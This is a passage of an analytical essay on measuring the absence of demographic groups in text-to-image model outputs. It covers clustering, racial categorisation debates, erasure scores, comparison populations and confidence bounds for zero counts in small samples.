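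The researchers also generated pictures of people in 146 professions, without mentioning ethnicity or gender, and worked out which of the 24 clusters each picture belonged to. If one cluster consists mostly of images from prompts with "Black" and "woman", and hardly any of the profession pictures fall into it, then the generator seldom responds to a request for a plumber or a lawyer with the kind of picture it produces when asked for a Black woman. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide the race of the people pictured. The method can also pick up variety within a group. With more clusters, "Latinx" women were prominent in two that differed in hair and skin tone, which a single label would have hidden.

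The method is of more limited use for studying missing groups. The clusters have no names, so the researchers still need the words in the prompts to describe who is missing. With 24 clusters for 68 prompts, a small group may share a cluster with a larger one, which would hide its absence. The method also can't detect the absence of a group that nobody included in the prompts, because that group has no cluster of its own, and the list of ethnicities was built around the US census.

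The most serious limitation of clustering is that it uses the generators' own pictures as the standard for what each group looks like. Images from prompts for Native Americans stood well apart from all the others, and Luccioni and colleagues link such clusters to stereotyped depictions. A picture of an accountant would have to resemble the stereotype to land in such a cluster. If none did, this might mean only that the generator doesn't draw accountants in costume, such as a headdress, and not that it shows no Native American accountants.

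*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls it a "grave error" to replace race with "race-like categories" found by an algorithm. Race is a social construction, but people sort each other by it and will read the new categories as race anyway. The warning applies only partly to *Stable Bias*, whose clusters remain tied to ethnic terms that someone wrote into the prompts.

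### Should anyone sort faces by race?

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) reject the labels altogether. In *Position*, they argue that the racial categories used in machine learning are American and don't suit the rest of the world, particularly Europe, where such categories are uncommon. They also argue that the categories erase people of mixed race and reinforce the outdated idea that races are natural kinds. The paper's lay summary adds that even methods for detecting bias use groups taken from US census labels.

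Benthall and Haynes (2019) explain in *Racial categories in machine learning* why better software wouldn't solve the problem. People assign race differently in different times and places, and they go by social class, supposed ancestry and government policy as well as looks. Racial statistics therefore don't reflect a stable "ground truth". If that is right, a classifier's 90% score for race measures only how often it matches the labels somebody assigned, because there is no underlying fact to check those labels against.

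The auditors mostly agree with this. Nuria Oliver co-wrote both *Position* and the audit by Wei and colleagues, who describe their four groups as a way to measure broad patterns in pictures, not as a claim about human beings. Mucher and colleagues accept that race can have no ground truth, especially for a generated face. They also point out that American law treats sorting people to hand out benefits or burdens differently from sorting them to investigate discrimination. They measure how the faces look to viewers, which they consider the right thing to measure.

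This defence is good but limited. If nearly everyone who looks at a generator's portraits sees them all as White, that is an important fact about the portraits, whatever race itself is. A generated person also can't be wronged by being mislabelled, as a real person can. But an auditor who relies on this defence has to say whose perception counts, and neither 19 volunteers recruited by word of mouth nor two members of a research team are a representative sample of any public. The defence is also hard to reconcile with an instruction to pick exactly one category, since viewers see some faces as mixed.

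Judging group membership by appearance makes it harder to compare generated faces with a census. Americans choose their own race and ethnicity on the census form, whereas a rater or classifier goes by looks. A woman who ticks "Hispanic" may look White to a stranger, so even a set of real photographs that matched the American population exactly could appear to contain too few Hispanic people.

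## How is absence turned into a number, and compared with whom?

Labelling the faces in a sample gives an auditor a count for each group, for example 610 faces in one, 390 in a second and none in a third. To turn these counts into a finding, the auditor has to choose a measure and, for nearly every measure, a comparison population. Either choice can determine whether a group counts as missing.

### Counts and cut-offs

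The simplest measure is a count of the generated faces that belong to the group. A count of zero needs no comparison population, and anyone who has the images can check it. But zero among fifty faces is much weaker evidence that the model leaves the group out than zero among fifty thousand, and the count doesn't show how common the group ought to have been.

Wei and colleagues allow for a few stray faces by calling a combination of gender, race and age near-zero if it accounts for fewer than ten faces in a thousand. But a fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for the size of the group. Only about one person in twenty in sub-Saharan Africa is 60 or older, so older Black women make up well under 1% of humanity, and a generator that matched the world's population exactly would still count as near-zero for them. A group with half the world's people would not count as near-zero even if it made up only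 1.1% of the faces.

### A ratio to the comparison rate

Dividing a group's rate in the model's output by its rate in the comparison population takes the group's size into account. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) did this for countries in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, using the probability that a language model completes a phrase such as "I live in" with each country's name. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

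Their definition has two parts. A country belongs to the *erasure set* if its true share, divided by the model's probability, exceeds a threshold r that is greater than 1:

p_true / p_model > r

Here p_true is the country's share of the English speakers in 127 countries. The size of the set shows how many countries the model neglects. To show how badly, the researchers add up one term for each country in the set and call the total erasure, or here the *erasure score*:

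erasure score = sum over the erasure set of p_true × log(p_true / p_model)

The logarithm grows as the shortfall gets worse, and p_true gives large populations more weight. The same formula works for faces. Suppose a group with 6% of the population gets 1% of the faces, and a group with 0.6% gets 0.1%. Both appear at a sixth of their true share, so both are in the set when r is 3. But the larger group adds 0.06 × ln 6, or about 0.108, to the score, and the smaller one adds about 0.011. The researchers wanted this weighting because neglecting a large population affects more users. As a result, a very small group can disappear with hardly any effect on the score, though it is still included in the set.

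The threshold of 3 has a technical origin. If the sum runs over all countries and not just the erased ones, the result is a standard quantity called the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL = sum over all groups of p_true × log(p_true / p_model)

Countries that a model mentions too often contribute negative terms to the KL divergence. When r is just above 1, the erasure score leaves out all of these terms, so it is higher than the KL divergence. Raising r also excludes countries that are only mildly underrepresented, which lowers the score. Among whole-number values of r, 3 brought the score closest to the KL divergence for all ten models in the study.

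Schwöbel and colleagues call the threshold of r = 3 a mathematical heuristic and mention a legal alternative. US employment guidelines treat a group's selection rate as substantially different if it falls below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, which would imply a threshold of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If Indigenous Australians are 4% of the population, a thousand portraits of Australians should include about forty. A model counts as erasing them at r = 3 if it produces thirteen or fewer, and at r = 1.25 if it produces thirty-one or fewer. Neither threshold is well justified for images, since the first is set to make two formulas agree and the second comes from a rule about how employers treat applicants.

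Of the 127 countries, 22 were in the erasure set of at least one model when r = 3. Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were in all ten sets.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers could read the probability of each country's name directly. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and averaged them over 955 phrasings of the prompt. No country ever got exactly zero. An image generator doesn't provide such probabilities for groups of people, so an auditor has to generate pictures and count.

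If none of the generated images show a group, the ratio of its population share to its image share is infinite. The group then enters the erasure set at every threshold, however small its share of the comparison population. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses US census figures in which non-Hispanic people who give Pacific Islander as their only race make up 0.19% of the population. In a thousand images, one such face gives a ratio of 1.9, which is below a threshold of 3, while none gives an infinite ratio. Because a single image can decide whether the group counts as erased, a ratio calculated from counts means little without a statement of its uncertainty.

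### Distances between whole distributions

Many audits report one number for all groups together. The most common is probably *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TVD = ½ × sum over all groups of |p_true − p_model|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is the proportion of faces that would have to change group for the generator to match the comparison population. Mucher and colleagues found an average distance of 0.31 between the image generator Flux Schnell and US census data, which means that 31 faces in a hundred would have to change group.

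That makes it good for comparing models but bad for noticing small groups. For example, suppose a population is 60% group A, 39% group B and 1% group C. One generator draws 61% A, 39% B and nobody from C. Another draws 61% A, 38% B and 1% C. Most people would say the first result is much worse. The table shows how the usual measures score the two generators.

| Measure | Group C vanishes | Group B slips from 39% to 38% |
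|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.005 | 0.00008 |
| KL divergence, population to model | Infinite | 0.0002 |
| KL divergence, model to population | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| Erasure score, r = 3 | Infinite | 0 |

Total variation distance is the same in both cases, but KL divergence is infinite in the first because the term for group C divides 0.01 by zero. An infinite score shows that a group is missing, but it is useless for comparing models, because a model that never draws a group that makes up 1% of the population gets the same score as one that never draws a group that makes up 40%.

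The usual fix is smoothing, adding a small amount to every count so that none is zero. If an auditor has a thousand images and adds one to each group's count, the KL divergence for the missing group falls to 0.014. Adding a thousandth instead of one gives 0.082, nearly six times as much. Both figures come from the same images, which give the auditor no basis for choosing the amount to add. Auditors who report a KL divergence for a sample with empty groups should therefore say how they dealt with the zeros.

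Another way to avoid an infinite result is to apply the formula in the opposite direction, from the model to the comparison population. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) does this with equal shares as the comparison. A group that never appears then adds nothing to the sum, so the result stays finite. In the example it is 0.010, all from the slight excess of group A. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It separates the two cases better than total variation distance does, but few readers would worry about a value of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

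Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, instead measure the largest gap in representation between generated and reference images across a chosen family of groups, including intersectional ones such as older Asian women. This can expose a gap that an average over several attributes would hide. But the gap is an absolute difference, so a group that makes up 1% of the reference population can never show a shortfall of more than one percentage point. The measure therefore picks up the absence of a small population only if the auditor chooses a reference set that gives it a larger share.

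Jung and colleagues also point out a limit on how finely anyone can divide people into groups. Combining 27 attributes produces more than seven billion groups, and measuring them all would take about as many images as there are people on Earth.

Schwöbel and colleagues rejected total variation distance because they wanted relative errors to count, so that small countries would matter. Their reasoning seems right for a claim about one missing group. The group's own rate and its comparison rate are more informative than any distance that pools it with other groups.

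### Similarity between sets of images

An auditor can also compare pictures without sorting anyone into groups. Ghosh and Caliskan did so in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), using Stable Diffusion 2.1, now several generations old. They wrote 136 prompts, which combined "person", "man", "woman" and "person of nonbinary gender" with six continents and 27 countries, and generated fifty images for each. They then scored pairs of images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from CLIP, a vision model. A score near 1 means that CLIP represents the two images similarly. To compare two prompts, they averaged the scores of all 2,500 pairs made up of one image from each.

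The images for "a person from Oceania" had an average similarity of 0.77 to those for Australia and 0.74 to those for New Zealand, but only 0.31 to those for Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan inferred that the model erases the Indigenous peoples of Oceania.

Average similarity can be the same whether a set of images includes some faces from a group or none. Suppose four of the fifty Oceanian faces look Papua New Guinean and score 0.80 against the Papua New Guinean set, while the other 46 score 0.27. The average is 0.31. It is also 0.31 if none of the fifty looks Papua New Guinean and every face scores 0.31.

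In the study's own tables, the images for "a person from Papua New Guinea" and "a man from Papua New Guinea" also had an average similarity of 0.31, although both sets were meant to show Papua New Guineans. So a score of 0.31 can't by itself show that a set leaves them out.

When Ghosh and Caliskan checked pairs of images by eye, their judgements agreed well with CLIP's scores. They also looked through the American images and found no Indigenous people, a result they describe as less verifiable. This count of zero is more direct evidence of absence than the similarity scores.

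They add that Indigenous people form a majority in Oceania as a whole, which doesn't fit United Nations population estimates. Oceania has about 46 million people, nearly 27 million of them in Australia and about 5 million in New Zealand. Even if everyone in the remaining countries and territories were Indigenous, they would number about 14 million. Adding roughly a million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and a million Māori brings the total to about 16 million, a little over a third of Oceania's population. Indigenous people do form a majority in Papua New Guinea and most of the island states.

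The correction weakens their argument less than it might seem. Papua New Guinea alone has almost a quarter of Oceania's people, so a proportional set of fifty would include eleven or twelve Papua New Guineans. If someone counted the faces and found none, they could easily argue under-representation even without an Indigenous majority.

CLIP's scores also may not reflect what people from a place would notice. For *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures of houses, weddings and other common things matched their own surroundings. They then checked, for pairs of pictures, whether CLIP gave the one residents preferred a higher score for matching a description that named the country. It did so 52.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also tried predicting a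 new picture's rating from the most similar picture that residents had already rated, but this was less accurate than always guessing the middle of the scale. CLIP may do better with faces than with these pictures of objects and places, but the results are a reason to be wary of using similarity as a substitute for asking people.

A more recent benchmark, *EMMA* (2025), subtracts one similarity from another. It measures how much closer the pictures for a neutral prompt are to those for a reference group than to those for some other group. This difference isn't a rate either. (The "concept erasure" in the benchmark's title is a different subject, the deliberate removal of a concept from a model.)

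### The choice of comparison population

Zheng and colleagues begin with a case in which six language models invented fictional US chief executives. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal gender split would make them 50%, so they are overrepresented whichever comparison is used.

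The choice of benchmark matters when a model's rate falls between the candidates. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images of "a lawyer in the United States" and a classifier labels 60 of the lawyers Black, or 6%. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, according to the bar association figure that Mucher and colleagues cite. In the census, 12% of residents are Black, not Hispanic, and report no other race. Equal shares among five racial groups would be 20% each. The model's rate is therefore slightly above the share of lawyers but below the other two benchmarks.

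| Comparison population | Black share | Share divided by the model's 6% | In the erasure set at r = 1.25? | In the erasure set at r = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers | 5% | 0.8 | No | No |
| US residents | 12% | 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Equal shares of five groups | 20% | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

The same sixty faces are slightly too many, half of what they should be, or less than a third, depending on the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of benchmark matters, using tens of thousands of invented characters in twelve countries and regions. When they used equal shares instead of resident populations, the Jensen-Shannon divergence for a given country, job and attribute changed by about 0.3 on average. Between 13% and 40% of cases switched between acceptable and unacceptable, depending on how large a divergence they tolerated.

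For a prompt such as "a person", the world's population is an obvious baseline, because the prompt names no country and people everywhere use these models. But nobody has counted the world's population by race. Wei and colleagues estimated it by assigning most countries to a single racial group and using national statistics for a few mixed ones, such as the United States. They put Latin America in "Others", although Brazil's census records 43% of its people as white and 10% as black. Using the world as the baseline can also reverse a ranking of generators. Of the three that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the furthest from the US census, but they note that its many Asian faces would fit the world's population better.

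When the prompt names a country, Zheng and colleagues favour comparing the images with its residents. "An engineer in Brazil" asks for an invented person, who could be anyone living there, so they give every resident equal weight, whatever jobs people like them now hold. They admit that others may reject their premise about whom the pictures ought to represent. The comparison also requires population statistics, which limited them to scoring race in five of their twelve places. Schwöbel and colleagues lacked figures on English speakers for some countries, mostly in central Africa. A country without a figure can't enter the erasure set, so any erasure of it goes uncounted.

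Workforce figures are a sensible reference when the picture is supposed to show the world as it is. If a newspaper illustrates a report on the legal profession with a set of lawyers who are 20% Black, readers may conclude that the barriers to joining it have gone. Jung and colleagues likewise want the reference to depend on the prompt, so that nobody faults a generator for drawing only men as players at the 2022 World Cup. But workforce figures partly result from unequal schooling and discrimination in hiring, so Zheng and colleagues accept them only if the auditor has declared that the aim is to reproduce the workforce. That seems fair, because someone who types "a lawyer" usually isn't asking for images that match the profession's demographics.

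An auditor might instead compare the images with the product's users, because they look for themselves in the pictures and don't find anyone like them. But outsiders seldom know who the users are. The standard is also partly circular, because if people stop using a product that never shows them, their share of its users falls and the product comes closer to meeting the standard.

Comparing a model's output with its training data shows only whether the model has made an existing imbalance worse. Schwöbel and colleagues found that the language model GPT-NeoX had an erasure score of 0.46 when compared with English-speaking populations. The score was only 0.08 when compared with how often each country's name occurs in the training text, so the model had mostly copied the imbalance in its data. This comparison helps in finding the cause, but using it as a standard of fairness would excuse any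 omission already in the training data.

Equal shares require no statistics about the world, and an invented person has no true race for the picture to get wrong. On this view, no group has a better claim than another to be the default. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) sets the expected share for each of six racial groups at a sixth of the faces. The weakness is that the result depends on how the groups are defined. With the eight categories of the US census instead of five, the equal share for the Black lawyers falls from 20% to 12.5%. The ratio drops to 2.1, so they leave the erasure set at r = 3 although no picture has changed. Zheng and colleagues add that equal shares for groups give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one.

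An aspiration is a mix that somebody would like to see, whatever the current statistics are. Mucher and colleagues ask whether a model should match today's share of Black lawyers, which is 5%, or show a more equal future, and they leave the answer to the schools and companies that buy these products. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user decide. Their software accepts equal shares, national or global statistics, or the user's own mix, and writes prompts for each group in those proportions. It records the chosen target so that others can inspect it and object. Stating the target is more honest than leaving it unstated, but doesn't show that the target is a good one. Zheng and colleagues say that a corrective target must specify its objective, which groups gain, how large the change is and how to share out what remains. Without these, they argue, an aspiration is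 only an intention and can't serve as a standard.

For an open prompt that names a country, the country's residents are probably the best default comparison, because this standard gives each person the same weight and doesn't depend on how the auditor divides up the categories. Reporting a second comparison lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the first. If a group falls short of every plausible comparison, the choice between them no longer matters much.

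### Peoples too small for proportion

Population share is least satisfactory as a standard for the smallest groups, because a generator can meet it and still rarely show them. Brazil's Indigenous peoples together make up 0.60% of its population in the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use. A generator that matched this exactly would show six Indigenous faces in a thousand, and someone who looked at fifty pictures would have about a 74% chance of seeing none. The Yanomami, who number roughly 30,000 in Brazil, would appear about once in 7,000 pictures.

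Giving every group an equal share doesn't help, because the Yanomami would get as many pictures as all white Brazilians. A more modest idea is to set a minimum share for each group. Zheng and colleagues point out that a minimum alone doesn't define a distribution, since someone still has to decide which groups it covers, how high it is and who gets the remaining pictures. Even a minimum of 1% would be impossible for Brazil's more than 300 Indigenous peoples, because their shares would add up to more than 300% of the pictures.

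A minimum share of the pictures of "a person from Brazil" can work for Indigenous Brazilians as one category, but pictures of a single people could then meet it on behalf of all the others. For a single small people, any share large enough to notice would be unfair to everyone else, so a prompt that names the people is the better test.

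## What can zero faces in a small sample prove?

When Ghosh and colleagues generated fifty images of "a person from Bangladesh", one viewer found no women among them and nobody from her own Indigenous community. The absence of women is far better evidence about the model. If half of the model's faces for that prompt were women, only about one in a quadrillion sets of fifty would contain none, but if 1% were from her community, most sets would contain nobody from it.

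### The chance of missing everyone

Call the model's true rate for a group p and the number of images n. One image fails to show the group with probability 1 − p. If the images are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next, the chance that all of them fail is the product of n such factors:

chance of seeing nobody = (1 − p)^n

For a 1% group and fifty images, this is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The table gives the chance for other rates and sample sizes.

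| Images | Rate 0.1% | Rate 1% | Rate 5% | Rate 13% | Rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 73.5% | 43.4% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 59.9% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 21.5% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 7.7% | 0.09% | Under 0.001% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
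| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

If a group makes up 1% of a population and a model generates its faces at that same rate, about 60% of samples of fifty faces will include no one from the group. Even a group that makes up a quarter of the generated faces will be missing from about 6% of samples of ten.

The Indian man who saw no urban pictures among his fifty would have accepted one or two, a rate of 2% or 4%. A model with a true rate of 2% would still produce no urban pictures in a set of fifty 36% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4% would do so 13% of the time. So his fifty pictures don't show that the model's rate is below what he would have accepted.

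### What a zero rules out

An auditor doesn't know the true rate and has to reason back to it from the zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, do this for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They look for the rate at which a zero would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

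If none of fifty generated images shows a face from a group, the upper bound on the group's true rate is 5.8% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of fifty-image samples would contain at least one such face. Every lower rate remains possible, including zero.

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the bound. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives it by taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. That gives 6% for fifty images, which is close enough, but 30% for ten images, when the exact figure is 26%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples above 30. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were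 reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In their example, a dye used in X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has the reaction. This doesn't show that the new dye is safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old risk. If the two dyes were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time.

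A zero shows under-representation only if the group's comparison rate is above the bound. Indigenous people make up 4% of Australia's population, which is below the 5.8% bound for fifty portraits. Finding no Indigenous faces in fifty portraits of Australians therefore can't show that the model produces them too rarely. With a hundred portraits, the bound falls to just under 3%, so finding none would show under-representation. When the comparison rate is below the bound, a zero is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the model represents the group adequately either.

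Software can give a different figure for the same data. GraphPad's statistics help page *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be too high, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit for fifty images is 7.1%.

Two common ways of estimating uncertainty fail when a sample contains no one from a group. The textbook margin of error depends on the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the margin is zero too. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws images from the sample, so it can never draw a group that the sample doesn't contain. Both methods produce an interval from 0% to 0%, which looks like perfect certainty. Wei and colleagues use the bootstrap for their distances between distributions, where it works better, but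 the combinations with no faces among a thousand need the exact bound, which cannot rule out rates of up to 0.3%.

### What the auditor believed beforehand

A confidence bound describes how often a method goes wrong over many samples. It doesn't give the probability that this model's rate is below 5.8%. To calculate that probability, an auditor has to start with a prior, meaning the probabilities they would have given each possible rate before the images existed, and update it with the results.

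The usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It is roughly equivalent to having already seen a + b images, of which a showed someone from the group. After n more images with no one from the group, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the expected rate is a / (a + b + n). The table shows what four auditors with different priors would conclude from the same fifty images.

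| Prior | What the auditor believed | Expected rate after 0 in 50 | 95% bound after 0 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rates near 0% or 100% are likelier | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Beta(4, 96) | The rate is probably near 4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Beta(1, 499) | The rate is probably well under 1% | 0.18% | 0.54% |

The first two priors are both standard ways to represent knowing nothing, yet one bound is 50% larger than the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that such priors aren't really neutral after a zero. These priors also put half of the probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare side effect or about the share of Indigenous faces among portraits of Australians. The paper recommends using what is known. An auditor might, for example,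 base the prior on earlier versions of the same model. The auditor should publish that prior, because it can determine almost the whole result, as it does in the last row of the table. There, the auditor expected a rate of 0.20% before seeing any pictures and 0.18% afterwards.

Readers who distrust priors can instead ask how strongly the zero favors one model over another. Suppose one model draws Indigenous Australians in 4% of images, their share of the population, and another draws them in 1%. The chance of a zero in fifty images is 13% under the first and 60.5% under the second, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the second model over the first by 4.7. Fifty images contain little evidence about a group whose share is only 1%, because a zero multiplies the odds of even the most extreme alternative, a model that never draws the group, over an accurate model by only 1.65.

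Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The upper bound overstated the false-alarm rate and so understated the chance that she had the disorder. An auditor who took 5.8% as the model's rate for Indigenous Australians would make the same mistake and conclude that the model showed too many of them, even though it had shown none.

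### How many images an audit needs

The formula also works in reverse, as Carter and Woolson point out, so an auditor can use it to choose the sample size:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

An auditor needs 299 images to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a group that appears in 1% of a model's images. If none of the 299 shows the group, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

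The conclusion that a group appears below its 1% share is weak, since a rate of 0.9% would also be below 1%. The threshold r = 3 requires showing that the group appears at less than a third of its share, here 0.33%, which by the formula takes 898 images with no one from the group. As a rule of thumb, showing that a group appears below its share p takes about 3/p such images, and showing that it appears below a third of its share takes about 9/p. For Indigenous Australians, the exact numbers are 74 and 224.

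The plan can fail even when the model does neglect the group. If the model draws a 1% group at a tenth of its share, 900 images will include at least one member about 59% of the time. A single sighting raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need roughly 1,400 images with only one member among them to make the same claim. It is better to allow for a sighting at the start than to discard the face and begin again, because even a model that gives the group its full 1% will produce a run of 299 images without it somewhere in a batch of 3,000 about four times in five.

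An auditor can use fewer images by choosing a prompt for which the group ought to be common. More than a quarter of the people in Australia's Northern Territory are Indigenous, so eleven images of "a person from the Northern Territory" can show what takes 74 images of "a person from Australia". Mucher and colleagues similarly picked the surnames, places and occupations in which each racial group has its highest share. The conclusion then covers only the prompts the auditor chose.

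### What published audits could have shown

Mucher and colleagues list the number of images per prompt in ten audits, including their own. The numbers range from six, in a 2024 audit by Zhou and colleagues with 1,016 prompts, to 10,000, in a 2025 audit by AlDahoul and colleagues with 40 prompts. For each sample size, the table below gives the smallest group whose complete absence from one prompt's images would be statistically significant at 95% confidence.

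| Images per prompt | Number of audits | Smallest share at which a zero shows under-representation | Smallest share at which a zero shows less than a third of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 39% | None |
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 1 | 14% | 42% |
| 30 | 1 | 9.5% | 29% |
| 50 | 1 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 100 | 2 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 2 | 0.99% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

Six or ten images from a single prompt can show that a model leaves out women, but not that it leaves out any US racial minority. Thirty images are enough to show that it leaves out Black Americans, who are about 12% of US residents, and a hundred are enough for Indigenous Australians. Only the largest audit could have shown anything about Indigenous Brazilians, who are 0.60% of Brazil's population, or people who give Pacific Islander as their only race, who are 0.19% of the US population.

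Most of the audits weren't designed to detect missing groups, so this isn't a ranking of them. According to Mucher and colleagues, earlier comparisons with census data averaged the white and non-white shares over many prompts, and a few images per prompt can be enough for that. Dai and colleagues recommend at least three seeds per prompt, which is well supported for their purpose of finding the scenes that lean most strongly towards a stereotype. Scores from two single seeds had a correlation of 0.62, while an average over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83, where 1 means no random error. But if a group is absent from three images, that rules out only rates above 63% for the group.

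*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* also has small samples within each group, though its total is larger. It requested five images for each combination of 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations, or 1,120 images per system. That is plenty for comparing all the nurses with all the lawyers, for example, but a trait missing from all five images of any one combination could still have a true rate of 45%.

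Pooling all 1,016 prompts, with six images each, gives a larger sample of 6,096 images. A group missing from all of them has an average rate below 0.05%. This bound holds even though rates differ between prompts, as long as every prompt has the same number of images. For a given average, unequal rates make a complete absence less likely than equal rates would, so the bound is, if anything, too high.

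The pooled result describes only the average over those prompts. Suppose a sample covers ten occupations with thirty images each, and no members of some group appear among the 300. The average rate is below 1%, but the group could still make up 9% of the plumbers if it never appeared in the other nine jobs. If a group does appear in the pool, all its members may come from one or two prompts.

Pooling makes most sense when the prompts are different ways of asking for the same thing. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) argues that single prompts and small samples can't characterise models whose output varies from run to run. It uses 3,200 images generated by two commercial systems from four neutral prompts with equivalent meanings. If the images were evenly divided, each system produced 400 per prompt and 1,600 in all. If none of a system's images showed anyone from a group, the upper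 bound on that group's rate would be 0.75% for one wording and 0.19% for the average of the four.

### Ten groups, six of them missing

So far the auditor has had one group in mind. In practice, people often look through a set of pictures and then report which groups are missing.

Suppose that ten groups each make up exactly 1% of both the comparison population and the faces a model generates. A sample of fifty faces will lack about six of the ten groups on average, and the chance that all ten appear is below one in ten thousand. An auditor who accuses the model of neglecting the missing groups will be wrong about all of them.

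A larger sample makes the mistake harder to spot. With 300 images, each group has only a 4.9% chance of being missing, but about 40% of samples will lack at least one of the ten. The ordinary bound for 300 images is 0.99%, just under each group's 1% share. An auditor who applies it to whichever group is missing will therefore wrongly conclude that a fair model underrepresents that group about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

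The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, k:

bound = 1 − (0.05/k)^(1/n), or approximately ln(k/0.05)/n

When an auditor checks ten groups instead of one, the upper bound on the share of a group with no faces in fifty images rises from 5.8% to 10%. To be 95% sure of seeing all ten groups when each makes up 1% of the model's output, the auditor needs 528 images, compared with 299 for a single group. For the 24 combinations of age, gender and race that Wei and colleagues examine, the bound after a thousand images rises from 0.30% to 0.62%.

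The right k is the number of groups whose absence the auditor would have reported, even if the auditor only wants to discuss those that turned out to be missing. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that counting only the missing groups breaks the guarantee, because the sample then determines which groups count. In the example with 300 images, an auditor who did this after finding one group missing would set k to 1 and get the uncorrected bound again.

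The number of possible categories can be hard to determine. Painsky gives the example of a 2006 New Zealand report that sorted cancers into 75 types. Māori women and girls under thirty had 58 new cases that year, covering only 37 of the types. The uncorrected upper bound on a missing type's share of cases is about 5%, and correcting for 75 types raises it to about 12%. But there are many more than 75 kinds of cancer, so the choice of 75 is somewhat arbitrary.

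Painsky therefore derives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of groups. It works because rates must add up to 100%, so only a few groups can be large, however many there are in total. The bound is about 9% for the New Zealand data, 10% for 50 images and about 2.2% for 300 images. An auditor can apply these figures to every missing group at once without listing the groups, provided that each face counts towards only one group.

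The simplest way to avoid the problem is to name the group before generating the images. Someone who has already looked at a first sample can use it to pick one missing group, then test for that group in 300 new images. Because the new images test only one group, the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### When a hundred images count as forty

All of these calculations assume that the images are independent. This holds if an auditor runs a model directly, with one prompt, unchanged settings and fresh random noise for each image. Reusing a seed breaks the assumption, because the model will normally produce the same picture again. Wei and colleagues write both that all their experiments used a fixed seed of 1024 and that they fixed no seed. Both statements could be true if 1024 only started a sequence of random numbers that gave each image its own noise, but audits should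 state how they seeded each image.

If a researcher uses the same five seeds for each of a hundred occupations, the five hundred images start from only five patterns of noise, so the faces may resemble each other from one occupation to the next.

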